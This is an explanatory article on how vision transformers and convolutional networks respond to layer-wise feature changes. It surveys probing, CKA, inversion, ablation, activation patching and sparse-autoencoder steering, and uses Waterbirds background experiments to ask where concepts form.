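# How Vision Transformers Respond to Feature Changes at Different Layers, and What This Shows About Where Concepts Form

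## Layers, features and concepts in vision transformers and convolutional networks

An image classifier is a neural network that takes the pixels of a picture and returns a score for each class on a fixed list. It computes these scores through a stack of layers, each of which turns the numbers it receives into a new set of numbers, called its activations. The two dominant designs are convolutional networks (CNNs) and vision transformers (ViTs). CNNs build their layers from small filters that combine neighbouring positions, while ViTs cut the picture into patches and use self-attention to mix information between all of them. In both designs, researchers find activations that track things people can name, such as a colour, a striped texture, a beak or a dog, but they disagree about where in the stack these concepts form. Much of their evidence comes from experiments that change something in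 the picture or inside one layer and measure the effect.

The Waterbirds dataset, for example, consists of waterbirds and landbirds pasted onto pictures of water or land, which makes four groups (*Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, 2026). About 95% of the training images in each class have the matching background (*On the Limits of Maximal Coding Rate Reduction for Out-of-Distribution Generalisation*, 2026), so a classifier trained on them can label a bird partly by the water behind it. At which layer does the concept "water" form in such a network, and how does altering it there affect the label?

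Wang and Lu (2026), in the unreviewed preprint *Inference Dynamics*, ran the same picture through a network with and without its original background. One layer at a time, they copied the activations at the background's location from the run without the original background into the run with it. This stopped undoing the background's effect on the prediction at a median of 57% of the way through a ViT and 61% of the way through a CNN. These depths show where activations at the background's location stop controlling the prediction. Because of how the layers work, that point can differ from where the network first represents a background concept such as "water".

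### From pixels to class token in a ViT

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the standard ViT. Its base model with 16-pixel patches is called ViT-B/16. The model divides a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels into a grid of 14 by 14, or 196, patches, each containing 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers. A learned linear map turns each patch into a vector, also of width 768 in this model. The network then adds a learned position vector, because self-attention by itself does not account for where a patch came from. The resulting vectors are called patch tokens. The network also adds a 197th vector, the class token (CLS), which starts out the same for every image and so contains no information about the picture at first.

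All 197 vectors then pass through 12 blocks. Write z(ℓ) for the full set of vectors after block ℓ. Each block makes two updates:

z′(ℓ) = z(ℓ−1) + MSA(LN(z(ℓ−1)))

z(ℓ) = z′(ℓ) + MLP(LN(z′(ℓ)))

LN is a normalisation step that rescales each vector. MSA is multi-head self-attention, the only place in the block where information passes from one token to another. The MLP is a small two-layer network that processes each token separately, widening it from 768 to 3,072 numbers and then narrowing it back to 768. In both lines, the block adds the result to the unchanged input, and that input term is the skip connection.

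Self-attention computes three vectors from each token: a query q, a key k and a value v. For a single attention head of width d, the operation is

A = softmax(q kᵀ / √d), SA(z) = A v

The product q kᵀ scores every query against every key. The softmax turns each token's scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the token receives the weighted average of all the values. Each block of ViT-B/16 runs 12 such heads in parallel, each of width 64, and a final linear map combines their outputs. In the bird picture, if a head's CLS query matches the keys of the water patches, that head will copy mostly water-patch content into CLS.

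The classifier computes its class scores from the final CLS vector alone, so water can affect the prediction only if some block has moved information about it from the patch tokens into CLS, directly or through other patches. Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2021) found in *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* that the later layers of ViTs make only limited updates to individual patches and mostly consolidate information in CLS.

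Each sublayer in ViT-B/16 adds its output to its input, so a token's final state is its starting vector plus 24 contributions, one from each attention sublayer and one from each MLP. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), a study of language models, calls this running sum the residual stream. *Talking Heads* reports that, in language models, early layers write features into small subspaces of the stream and later layers read them out. The same description applies to ViTs because their update equations have the same form. Whatever an early block adds stays in the sum until a later block cancels it, so finding a feature at block 9 does not show that block 9 computed it.

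### Residual stages and the designs in between

The CNN in most of these comparisons is ResNet-50, from *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015). Its blocks also have skip connections, so a block with input x returns y = F(x) + x, where F consists of three convolutions. The network keeps a set of numbers, called channels, for each position. The first and third convolutions combine the channels at a single position, and the middle one combines a 3 by 3 neighbourhood of positions, using the same filter weights everywhere in the image.

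ResNet-50 groups its 16 blocks into four stages of 3, 4, 6 and 3. For a 224-pixel image, the first stage works on a grid of 56 by 56 positions, and each later stage halves each side of the grid, to 28, 14 and 7. The network then averages over the 49 remaining positions and computes the class scores from the average. There is no class token, so in principle every position contributes directly to the prediction. Unlike in a ViT, early content can't pass through the running sum unaltered, because a ResNet block sets negative values to zero after the addition and the skip connection needs a learned projection wherever the number of channels changes.

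A ResNet and a ViT thus differ in many ways at once, and two later designs fall partway between them. *Swin Transformer* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2021) keeps self-attention but computes it only inside windows of 7 by 7 patches, starting with patches of 4 by 4 pixels. Alternate blocks shift the windows by about half their width so that information can cross the borders. Between stages the network merges each group of 2 by 2 neighbouring patches, so a 224-pixel image passes through the same grid sizes as in ResNet-50. In the last stage the grid is only 7 by 7, so one window covers all of it and attention is global.

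Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022), in *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, built ConvNeXt by changing a ResNet step by step to resemble Swin, without adding attention. They cut the image into 4-pixel patches at the start, enlarged the filters to 7 by 7, and made each spatial filter act on one channel at a time, with separate steps to mix the channels. This separates spatial mixing from channel mixing, as attention and the MLP do in a transformer block. ConvNeXt's accuracy is competitive with Swin's. Before any of these changes, a modern training recipe alone had raised the ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 78.8% on ImageNet, the standard classification benchmark. Differences between an off-the-shelf ResNet and an off-the-shelf ViT may therefore come from training as well as attention.

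### How far information can travel

The receptive field of a unit is the region of the input on which its value depends. In a CNN the field starts small and grows with every layer, because each 3 by 3 filter combines units that cover slightly different regions. It grows faster once the network has shrunk the grid. The filter sizes and strides of ResNet-50 give fields 35, 99, 291 and 483 pixels wide at the ends of the four stages. The *receptive field* code library, which accompanies *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Araujo, Norris and Sim, 2019), also lists 483 pixels for the full network. A unit at the end of the first stage may therefore respond to ripples, but it cannot respond to the combination of a bird and a shoreline 100 pixels away.

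Those widths are upper limits. In *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) showed that a pixel's influence on a unit falls off from the centre of the field roughly as a bell curve, because central pixels reach the unit along many paths through the network and edge pixels reach it along very few. For n stacked layers of k by k filters with equal weights, the standard deviation of that curve is √(n(k² − 1)/12) pixels. Twenty layers of 3 by 3 filters have a theoretical field 41 pixels wide, but the standard deviation is under 4 pixels. The theoretical width grows in proportion to n, while the effective width grows only with the square root of n. Shrinking the grid widens the effective field considerably, and skip connections narrow it.

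A ViT has no such limit, because every row of the attention matrix A has an entry for every token. A patch in one corner can therefore draw on the opposite corner in the first block. Trained networks make partial use of this. Dosovitskiy and colleagues computed the average distance from which each head draws its information. In the lowest layers, some heads already attended to most of the image while others attended mainly to nearby patches, and the distances increased with depth. Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021), in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, found the same mixture in ViTs trained on a very large dataset. They also found that effective receptive fields grew gradually in ResNets but became much more global about halfway through ViTs. Even then, a patch token depended strongly on its own patch, because the skip connections carry the original content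 forward.

All this weakens the link between a token's position and its content. After one block of attention, a token that began as a patch of water may contain information about the bird, and a token that began as part of the bird may contain information about the water. *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (2026) encountered this problem with a method that breaks activations down into named concepts. On CNNs, the concepts appeared on the correct part of the object. On the patch tokens of ViT-B/16, the method still reconstructed the activations, but concepts for parts and poses no longer appeared in the correct places. A few concepts defined by colour or texture, such as "yellow peel" on a banana, still did.

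### Features, concepts and two senses of manipulation

A concept is a property of images that people can name, such as a colour, a texture, an object part or an object class. A feature is a single unit, or a direction in a layer's activations, that responds to some property of the image. A direction is a weighted combination of units, so a layer can have features that no single unit isolates. A feature may correspond only loosely to a concept. Researchers connect the two by inspection or by measurement, for instance with a probe, which is a simple classifier trained to predict the property from the activations.

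Water-related concepts have been reported in both early and late layers. *From Noise to Narrative* (2025) lists a feature for water-like backgrounds with birds in front among its examples from layers 1 and 2 of a transformer. The feature comes from a sparse autoencoder, a model that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. *FaCT* (2025), which builds concepts into the classifier itself, lists "Shoreline" among the late-layer concepts of a CNN. Both could be right, because a feature that responds to a bluish, rippled texture would pick out many pictures of lakes, and a person looking at those pictures might well name it "water" even if nothing in the layer yet distinguishes a lake from a wet road. Where a concept forms therefore depends partly on how much a feature has to distinguish before it is given the concept's name.

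"Feature-level manipulation" can mean two things, and experiments of both kinds appear in the same debates. The first is changing a nameable property of the image. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) turned the backgrounds of Waterbirds images grey, or removed patches of background while leaving the bird intact, and found that vision models were sensitive to these changes. In such experiments, the whole network processes an altered image, so every layer may respond. The second is changing the activations inside one layer while leaving everything before that layer as it was. Wang and Lu's swap does this, and it can target a location, a unit or a single direction.

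Bhojanapalli and colleagues similarly distinguish perturbations of the input from perturbations of the model. Many of their input perturbations are noise or blur, which correspond to no particular concept, and their model perturbations remove whole layers. Their results are more informative about how fragile the network is overall than about any one feature.

### Robustness at a layer

Suppose an experimenter changes the activations at layer ℓ and then runs the rest of the network. The network is robust to that change at that layer if later activations or the class scores move little. Robustness depends on the kind of change, so a network may be robust at block 3 to a shift in colour but sensitive there to a shift in texture, and a random change of the same length may have less effect than either. Comparing layers also requires some care, because a change of fixed length may be large relative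 to the residual stream in early layers and small relative to it in later ones.

*From Edges to Depth* (2026) tested a direction in a ViT's 768-dimensional representation that tracks how far parts of the scene are from the camera. Swapping it at layer 8 left 76% of the effect at layer 9 and 18% at layer 12. Swapping it at layer 1 left 12% one layer later and eventually 0.6%. If the residual stream merely carried the information along, the effect would have stayed near 100%, so later blocks must partly overwrite the direction and recompute it from the rest of the representation. By the definition above, the network is robust at layer 1 and much less so at layer 8. *From Edges to Depth* instead calls the direction at layer 8 robust, because a change to it persists.

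A change can also affect later content and the class scores differently. A change to the water patches may fade from the patch tokens within a few blocks but still alter the label if the changed content reached CLS before it faded. A change can also persist in the patch tokens to the end without reaching CLS, which leaves the class scores unaffected.

### Three views of where concepts form

One view is that concepts form in order, from colours and lines in early layers to objects in late ones. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports this progression for three ViTs, and *LSA-PAST* (2026) assumes it when choosing where to place its trainable modules. A second view is that concepts are spread over depth, with simple and complex content side by side in many layers. Evidence for this view includes Raghu and colleagues' finding that the lower and higher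 layers of a ViT resemble each other far more than those of a ResNet do. A third view is that the layer where a concept can be detected may differ from the layer where the model uses it. For example, a probe may be able to read "water" at one layer while "water" affects the label at another.

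## How the response of a layer is measured

Researchers can measure the response of a ViT layer by training a probe on its activations, comparing the activations across two versions of a picture, or overwriting them and recording the change in the class score. These methods can give different answers about whether, for example, "water" forms at block 4 of the same network. Probes and similarity measures only read activations, so they can show what information a layer contains, but not whether later layers use it. Testing that requires changing the activations and running the rest of the network.

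### Linear probes and control tasks

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the standard reading method. The experimenter freezes the trained network, passes labelled pictures through it, records a vector h at one layer for each picture, and fits

p = softmax(W h + b)

where p holds the probabilities of the possible labels, say "water" and "land". Training adjusts only W and b. Accuracy on new pictures then measures how well a linear boundary separates the labels at that layer, and repeating the fit at every layer gives a curve over depth. In a ViT the experimenter also has to choose which token supplies h. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, who worked with a ViT fine-tuned to count shapes, trained separate probes on object tokens, background tokens and CLS. Researchers call a property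 decodable wherever a probe can read it, whether or not the network uses it.

A flexible enough probe can do well by memorising, and its accuracy then reflects the probe more than the layer. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for language models. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, kept that label wherever the word occurred, and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. The layer has no reason to encode these labels, so only the probe itself can learn them. The check compares two accuracies:

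selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A probe that scores 92% on the real task and 55% on the control has a selectivity of 37 points. One that scores 95% and 90% has a selectivity of only 5, although its raw accuracy is higher. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) illustrates the problem using the word "walk", which a probe can label as a verb without any information about its role in the sentence. For pictures, a comparable control might give all pictures of the same object class the same randomly chosen label. On one of their tasks, Hewitt and Liang found linear probes more selective than small neural networks at similar accuracy, which is a reason to use linear probes.

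*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises this check because the best model for a control task is a pure memoriser, so the task may be little like the real one. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) says that high selectivity indicates that the layer genuinely encodes the target property, which seems too strong when two properties usually occur together. On the Waterbirds training images, for example, a probe for "water" that used only the type of bird would still be right about 95% of the time. Random labels would not expose this, but testing the probe on images where each type of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds would. The main weakness would remain, because even a probe that does read "water" doesn't show whether any later layer reads it too.

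### Comparing whole layers with CKA

A probe needs a property chosen in advance. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, brought to the comparison of networks, needs none. Let X be a table of activations from one layer, with a row for each picture and a column for each unit, and let Y be the table for the same pictures at another layer. After subtracting each column's mean,

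CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The formula amounts to computing, in each layer, the dot product between every pair of pictures, and then taking the cosine between the two resulting tables. A value of 1 means that both layers arrange the pictures in the same way, up to rotation and overall scale. Raghu and colleagues used CKA to compare the layers of ViTs and ResNets.

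The same formula can measure a layer's response when X holds the layer's activations for the original inputs and Y holds its activations for the altered ones. *How Perturbations Propagate* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to track the effects of typos and shuffled words through language models.

Rotating the activation space or multiplying all activations by the same number does not change CKA, so it can compare networks whose activations differ in overall scale. Kornblith and colleagues deliberately chose an index that does change when individual units are scaled by different factors. They proved that an index that ignored all invertible linear changes could not distinguish between layers with as many independent units as there are pictures.

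A drawback of CKA is that it is sensitive to a few large activations, because it weights each direction by how much the activations vary along it. *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2022) studied large ResNets in which long runs of layers had very high CKA with each other. A small group of pictures with unusually large activations caused the pattern. These pictures had blue backgrounds in one network and white backgrounds in another that differed only in its random starting weights. When the researchers left out the 10% most dominant pictures, the pattern disappeared in all three training runs they examined.

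Large activations can also make similar layers look different. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, took two identical sets of activations and moved a single picture's vector further and further away in one of them. For n pictures, CKA between the sets approaches

(1 / (n − 1)) × (‖v‖² / average ‖x‖²) × √d

where v is the picture's centred vector before the move, the average runs over all pictures, and d estimates how many directions the activations effectively use. With 10,000 pictures, d = 100 and a vector of average length, the limit is about 0.001. The next layer might ignore the move altogether if its weights are orthogonal to it. Davari and colleagues also cite the opposite failure, in which removing low-variance directions hurt probe accuracy considerably but hardly moved CKA. A small but useful "water" direction could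 disappear in the same way.

Some researchers therefore drop the largest units before computing CKA. Chan and colleagues removed the five with the highest variance. *LastOPD* (2026) found that the largest unit in each of five language models was on average 32 to 83 times the size of the median unit, and recomputed CKA without the top 1%. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) notes that duplicated or redundant features also affect the raw score.

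Sample size causes a separate problem, because every picture resembles itself in both tables, so the diagonals agree even when nothing else does. In *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026), the ordinary estimate of CKA rose after the researchers added noise or shuffled which items were matched, and they used a debiased version instead. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, show that CKA has no entirely unbiased estimator, although a closely related distance does. Even a perfect estimate of CKA would describe the layer as a whole and would not identify which concepts changed.

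### Naming features and reconstructing pictures

Researchers usually label a unit or feature by collecting the pictures that activate it most and looking for what they share. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) did this in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* for CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. The top pictures for ordinary units mixed unrelated content, while some features from sparse autoencoders (SAEs) responded most to land backgrounds, water backgrounds or blond hair. This method can suggest concepts that nobody thought to probe for. Its main weakness is that the top pictures are a small, extreme sample. A feature named "water" from its twenty strongest pictures may also respond weakly to thousands of skies and blue walls, and those weak responses may also affect later layers.

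Feature inversion avoids names and tries to recover the picture itself. In the classic version, the experimenter trains a second network D for each layer, which takes that layer's activations h(x) and minimises the average of

‖x − D(h(x))‖²

over many pictures x. Because it minimises squared error, D produces roughly the average of all pictures compatible with the activations. If a layer has discarded the exact colour of a bus, the reconstruction tends towards a typical bus colour. Rathjens, Reyhanian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Transformer-based Vision Models through Inversion*, reduced the cost by training a small inverse for each stage and chaining them. For 12 equal stages, their estimate implies 6.5 times as many parameters for the classic version as for theirs. They distinguish the method from activation maximisation, which synthesises a picture that excites a chosen unit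 and so shows what that unit responds to, with no particular input to recover.

An experimenter can also edit the activations before reconstructing the image from them. Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues (2025), in *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis*, trained a reconstructor on the final patch tokens of frozen image encoders, using 115,000 photographs. They took pairs of pictures that were identical except that red and blue were swapped, and fitted a single rotation or reflection that mapped the tokens of one picture to those of the other. Applying this transformation to the tokens changes the colours in the reconstruction, so the effect of the edit is easy to inspect.

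Reconstructions depend on D as well as on the layer. A powerful D can fill in details from what it learned about photographs in general, and a weak one can miss details that are present. Good reconstructions from a ViT should not be surprising, because the network has room to keep almost everything. The patch tokens of ViT-B/16 together hold exactly as many numbers as a 224×224 colour image. Like a probe, the method cannot show which preserved details affect the class score.

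### Removing blocks and adding noise

The most direct way to test whether a layer matters is to remove it and measure the drop in accuracy. In a ViT, the experimenter sets the output of one attention sublayer, one MLP or a whole block to zero, so that only the skip connection carries the tokens forward. In ResNet-50, a skip connection can pass the input on unchanged only at the 12 blocks that keep the same number of channels.

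A graded version deletes only part of a layer. *Task complexity shapes internal representations and robustness in neural networks* (2025) reports pruning connections in a small transformer one layer at a time and using CKA to track the effect through later layers. Pruning up to 40% of the connections in the layer that encodes position left CKA high throughout.

A large drop in performance after a block is removed shows that the rest of the network, as trained, depends on something the block contributed. It does not show what that contribution was, since the block may have updated hundreds of features at once. A small drop is harder to interpret, because another block may contribute the same thing or later layers may compensate for the removal.

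Noise allows finer control over the size of the change. Borras, Klein and Fröning (2022), in *Walking Noise*, added random numbers with standard deviation σ to the activations after a single layer, measured accuracy as σ grew, and then moved the noise to the next layer. They fitted the accuracies with an S-shaped curve:

accuracy(σ) = a_min + (a_max − a_min) / (1 + e^((σ − μ)/s))

Here a_max is the best accuracy, a_min is usually chance accuracy, and s sets the steepness of the curve. The midpoint μ is the noise level at which accuracy has fallen halfway from a_max to a_min. For a ten-class task with a best accuracy of 90% and chance accuracy of 10%, accuracy at μ is 50%.

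The experiment has limited use for locating concepts. Borras and colleagues designed it for noisy computing hardware and often injected noise during training too, so μ partly measures what a network can learn to tolerate. They also expressed σ in absolute units, so a layer can become more robust by producing larger activations, and some of their networks did this by increasing their weights. When they multiplied the activations by the noise instead of adding it, some layers learned to encode information as either zero or any large value, and tolerated noise with a standard deviation of up to 10 billion. All the networks were small, and none used attention.

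Noise is also a poor test of any one feature. In a 768-dimensional layer, a random change has on average only 1/768 of its squared length along a given direction, or about 3.6% of its length. A network could therefore keep the same label under a lot of noise at a layer where a small change along the "water" direction would alter it.

### Activation replacement and the recovery score

Activation replacement, also called activation patching, targets specific content by borrowing activations from a second picture. The experimenter runs the network on a source picture and a target picture and stores the activations. The target then runs again, but at one layer ℓ the chosen tokens i take the source's values:

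h_target(ℓ, i) ← h_source(ℓ, i)

The remaining layers process the mixture as usual. If the prediction moves towards the source's prediction, the replaced tokens at that layer influence it.

The method works best with matched pairs of pictures. Huang and Chang used black shapes that filled whole patches of a ViT-B/32, and made the second picture by deleting a shape, so every token in one picture had a clear counterpart in the other. They copied activations in both directions. Putting a shape's tokens into the picture without it tests whether they can raise the count, and putting empty tokens into the full picture tests whether the count depends on the shape's tokens. They measured the difference between the scores for "2" and "1", which cancels any shift common to both.

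A recovery score puts such results on a common scale. The class logit is the score for a class before the softmax turns scores into probabilities. Let z(x) be the "waterbird" logit for the original picture x, and z(x′) the logit for the matched picture x′ without the water. The experimenter runs x again with the tokens at the water's location taken from x′ at one block, and calls the resulting logit z(replaced). Then

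R = (z(x) − z(replaced)) / (z(x) − z(x′))

Suppose z(x) = 9 and z(x′) = 4, so removing the water from the picture lowers z by 5. If replacement at block 3 gives z = 4.5, then R = (9 − 4.5)/5 = 0.9. If replacement at block 10 gives z = 8.5, then R = (9 − 8.5)/5 = 0.1.

Replacing the water tokens at block 3 reproduces 90% of the effect of removing the water, so most of the water's influence on the label still passes through those tokens. By block 10 they account for little of it. The high score at block 3 does not show that the concept "water" forms there, because a high score should be expected at an early block even if the tokens contain only colours and ripples that later blocks have yet to interpret. Replacing the same patches before the first block turns x into x′ and gives R = 1, although no concept has formed at that point.

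The water tokens at block 10 may still contain information about water even if R = 0.1. Attention may already have copied that information into CLS or the bird's tokens, so that replacing the water tokens has little effect on the output. The experimenter can check this by replacing CLS at each block and seeing whether R for CLS rises as R for the water tokens falls. Replacing all tokens together would not help, because the rest of the network would run exactly as it does on x′ and R would equal 1 at every block.

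The two scores in the example add up to 1 only by coincidence. They measure the same influence at successive points on its way to the output, so they are not shares of a total. R can exceed 1 or fall below 0, and it is unstable when the cue has little effect on the logit. If removing the water lowered the logit by only 0.2, an accidental shift of 0.1 would change R by 0.5.

Chan and colleagues use the same ratio in the other direction, placing activations from the clean text into the run on the altered text. The two directions can give different results because the rest of the network is nonlinear. The result also depends on which output is scored. On shuffled text, Chan and colleagues correlated an attention head's tendency to copy words with the recovery from replacing that head. The correlation was 0.60 when they scored the model's prediction error and 0.34 when they scored the text it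 generated.

### Steering one feature

Replacing a token changes everything in it. Steering with an SAE changes one feature and leaves the rest alone. The encoder first turns an activation vector h into feature strengths f₁, f₂ and so on, most of them zero. The decoder multiplies each strength by that feature's direction n, a vector of length 1, and adds the results together with a fixed vector b. The sum does not match h exactly, so

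h = f₁n₁ + f₂n₂ + … + b + ε

where ε is the reconstruction error. To steer feature k, the experimenter changes its strength from f_k to a chosen value s, decodes, and adds back ε. Everything else cancels, which leaves

h_new = h + (s − f_k) n_k

Setting s to zero suppresses the feature, and a large s amplifies it. Either change moves the layer's activation a known distance along one direction. The experimenter adds back ε, the part of the activation that the SAE failed to capture, because the effect of losing it could be mistaken for the effect of the feature.

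Steering gives a second way to label features. Joseph and colleagues set a feature to a high value in all patches and recorded how CLIP's probabilities shifted over a vocabulary of about 5,000 words. One feature moved nearly all the probability to "dragon". They measure steerability by squaring the changes in probability, so a feature that spreads its effect evenly over m words scores 1/m. Of 12,000 features in a late layer, 1,322 scored above 0.10, which corresponds to an even spread over fewer than ten words. The many others may have scored lower because the word list lacks the right term, or because they act only in combination with other features. A feature can also concentrate its effect on words that are unrelated to each other, such as "carrot" and "organization".

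The main weakness of the method is that its features come from a separately trained dictionary. The SAEs at blocks 4 and 8 have different dictionaries, so the "water feature" at one block may not represent the same concept as the "water feature" at the other. In Joseph and colleagues' SAEs, a single patch token typically activated 300 to 700 features. If several of them respond to water, suppressing one may change little even if the network relies heavily on information about water.

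### Activations the network has never met

Later layers learned to process the activations that earlier layers produce for real pictures. Training did not shape their behaviour outside that range, so a wrong prediction there may reflect how they react to unusual input more than what the changed layer contributes. Setting a unit to zero can create such input. If the unit normally takes values around 8 with a standard deviation of 1, zero is eight standard deviations below its mean. The neutral value for the next layer may be 8, so a zero is not equivalent to "no water".

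Random noise has a similar problem. Davari and colleagues note that a layer's activations effectively use far fewer directions than the layer has units. If they varied along only 50 of 768 directions, about 93% of the squared length of evenly spread noise would fall along the other 718, where the inputs to later layers rarely vary. Large noise also lengthens each token's vector, and the normalisation step in the next ViT sublayer then shrinks the original content along with the noise. Strong steering carries the same risk, which Joseph and colleagues suggest as one explanation for features with diffuse effects.

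Using vectors from a matched picture reduces the problem because the network computed each inserted vector at the same layer and position for a similar picture. The means and the correlations between units are therefore realistic within each token, but the combination of tokens can still be unusual. For example, by block 10 the bird's tokens may contain information about a lake, even though the replaced tokens no longer do. The choice of matched picture also matters. A picture with a grey rectangle in place of the water may be unlike anything in the training set. A familiar replacement background avoids this but introduces a new cue.

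### Comparing depth and size across networks

Most comparisons give depth as a fraction of all blocks, because block 8 is two-thirds of the way through ViT-B/16 but only halfway through ResNet-50. This puts the curves on one axis, but the same fraction is not equivalent in the two designs, because their receptive fields grow differently. Fractions are also coarse, since one block of a 12-block ViT covers 8.3 percentage points, about twice the gap between Wang and Lu's median depths for ViTs and CNNs.

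Chan and colleagues left out CKA comparisons between model families, partly because the layer counts differed. One can instead compute CKA between every layer of one network and every layer of the other on the same pictures, and see which layers match best. Kornblith and colleagues used CKA to match layers between networks of different widths. Matches found this way are still sensitive to large activations.

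The absolute size of an internal change means little when comparing layers. Suppose one layer's activations have a standard deviation of 2 and its midpoint noise level is 1, while another's have a standard deviation of 20 and a midpoint of 5. The second layer tolerates five times as much noise in absolute terms, but half as much relative to its own activations. Dividing by the total length of the activation vector is less safe if a few units dominate it. In a 768-unit layer where one unit has the value 80 and all the others 1, the vector's length is about 85. A 10% change would then be 8.5, which is very large for a unit whose value is 1. Dividing by the usual spread of activations along the direction of the change avoids this problem.

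Making the same edit to the same pictures in both networks avoids having to choose the size of an internal change, and R expresses each result relative to that network's total response. A ViT and a CNN could therefore both have R = 0.5 at mid-depth even if removing the water lowers the logit by 5 points in one and 0.5 in the other. A comparison should also report the total change in each network and, because logit scales differ between networks, ideally the share of pictures whose predicted label changes.

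## The view that concepts form in order, from simple to complex

The small receptive fields of a CNN's early layers force it to start with local content such as colours and edges. Self-attention has no such limit, so nothing in a ViT's architecture prevents a unit in block 2 from responding to dogs. Those who hold that concepts form in order see this freedom as the best argument for their view. If simple concepts still appear early and objects late when the design does not require it, then the order probably reflects what image recognition requires, and a block's depth indicates which concepts form there. *From Colors to Classes* (Dorszewski, Tětková et al., 2025) suggests that complex concepts may need the several nonlinear steps that only depth provides.

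### Pictures optimised to excite a unit

An early statement of the view for ViTs came from Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022), in *What Do Vision Transformers Learn?* They used activation maximisation, which starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels step by step to excite one chosen unit. For unit i at block ℓ, the quantity to maximise is

Σₚ A(ℓ, p, i)

where A is the unit's activation and the sum runs over all patches p. A penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels keeps the picture smooth. Next to each synthetic picture they placed the photographs that excited the unit most, with a map of the patches where it responded.

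The synthetic pictures showed edges and textures for early blocks, parts for middle blocks, and whole objects for deep blocks. Ghiasi and colleagues got clear pictures from the 3,072 hidden units inside each MLP, but queries, keys and values gave high-frequency patterns that looked much the same in early and deep blocks. They suspect that these narrower vectors mix too many features. Their evidence for an order therefore comes from the MLPs, and little of it applies to attention.

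They also found that patch tokens keep their spatial meaning until the last attention block. In a photograph of a lizard on a gravel road, a unit in layer 5 responded on almost all the rocky patches but not on the lizard, while a unit for shopping carts in the last layer responded fairly evenly across the whole picture. This fits the ordered view, because a ViT can build concepts from local content, much as a CNN does, if its tokens mostly describe their own part of the picture.

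To test where global information gathers, Ghiasi and colleagues gave CLS access to the patches only in the last of ViT-B/16's 12 blocks. Accuracy on ImageNet fell from 84.2% to 78.6%. They then applied the trained classifier to individual patch tokens from the final layer, which averaged 75.8% accuracy. They concluded that CLS collects global information mostly in the last block. The first test supports a weaker claim, that CLS can collect most of this information in the last block when it has no earlier access to the patches. In an intact network, CLS may start collecting it earlier. Wang and Lu's background swaps suggest that some information leaves its original patches well before the last block.

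### Labelling units with words

Dorszewski and colleagues measured the progression in four ViTs with the same 12-block architecture but different training. One learned from labelled pictures, CLIP from captions, and DINOv2 from pictures alone. The fourth, a masked autoencoder (MAE), learned to fill in hidden parts of pictures. They labelled the 768 output units of each block's MLP with a method that Oikarinen and Weng introduced in *CLIP-Dissect* (2022). It uses CLIP to score how well each of 20,000 common English words fits each of 113,305 pictures. For each unit, it takes the set B of pictures that excite the unit most and chooses the word c with the highest value of

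log E[p(c | B)] − λ log p(c)

The first term rewards words that fit those pictures, and the second penalises words that would fit almost any picture. Dorszewski and colleagues kept only the units that scored above their layer's average, which left roughly 310 to 330 per ViT layer, or just over 40% of the units. The labels for these units used 1,450 different words, which the researchers sorted into categories with the help of two chatbots.

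| Category | Different words | Share of labelled units over depth |
|---|---|---|
| Colours | 45 | Largest category in the first layer, almost absent in the last |
| Textures and materials | 74 | Mainly early and middle layers; almost half of the middle-layer units in MAE |
| Objects and machines | 449 | Small at first, large in late layers |
| Natural elements and organisms | 254 | Small at first, large in late layers, especially in DINOv2 and the supervised ViT |
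| Places and buildings | 270 | Mostly stable, with a middle-layer peak in DINOv2 |
| Activities | 154 | Mostly stable, but about 25% in CLIP's late layers |

ResNet-50 showed the same general trend, but its middle layers had more textures, while those of the ViTs had more objects and natural elements. Other studies of CLIP found the same order. *Mysteries of the Deep* (2025) matched concept words to the layers of a 12-block CLIP model on eight datasets and found that colours and textures peaked in layers 2 to 5, while objects and activities peaked in layers 9 to 12. *VisualScratchpad* (2026) trained SAEs on six layers of a 24-layer CLIP model and found object shapes as early as the middle layers and scene-level events in the late ones. So the order seems more consistent than the depth at which any one kind of concept appears.

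The number of distinct concepts also rose, from under 100 in early layers to about twice as many in late ones. In the first layer of the supervised ViT, 19 units had the label "green", whereas most labels in late layers occurred only once or twice. Part of this rise may come from the vocabulary, which has ten times as many object words as colour words. A layer full of colour units will therefore tend to have fewer distinct labels, even if its units respond to 300 different shades.

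*Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)* (2024) found the opposite trend in CNNs and transformers, with more but weaker concepts in early layers and only about two near the end, typically a class's object and its background. The two counts are compatible because Dorszewski and colleagues pooled labels over images of all kinds, while the late concepts in *VCC* describe images of one class. Neither count is good evidence of how much a layer represents overall.

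### Training changes which concepts appear where

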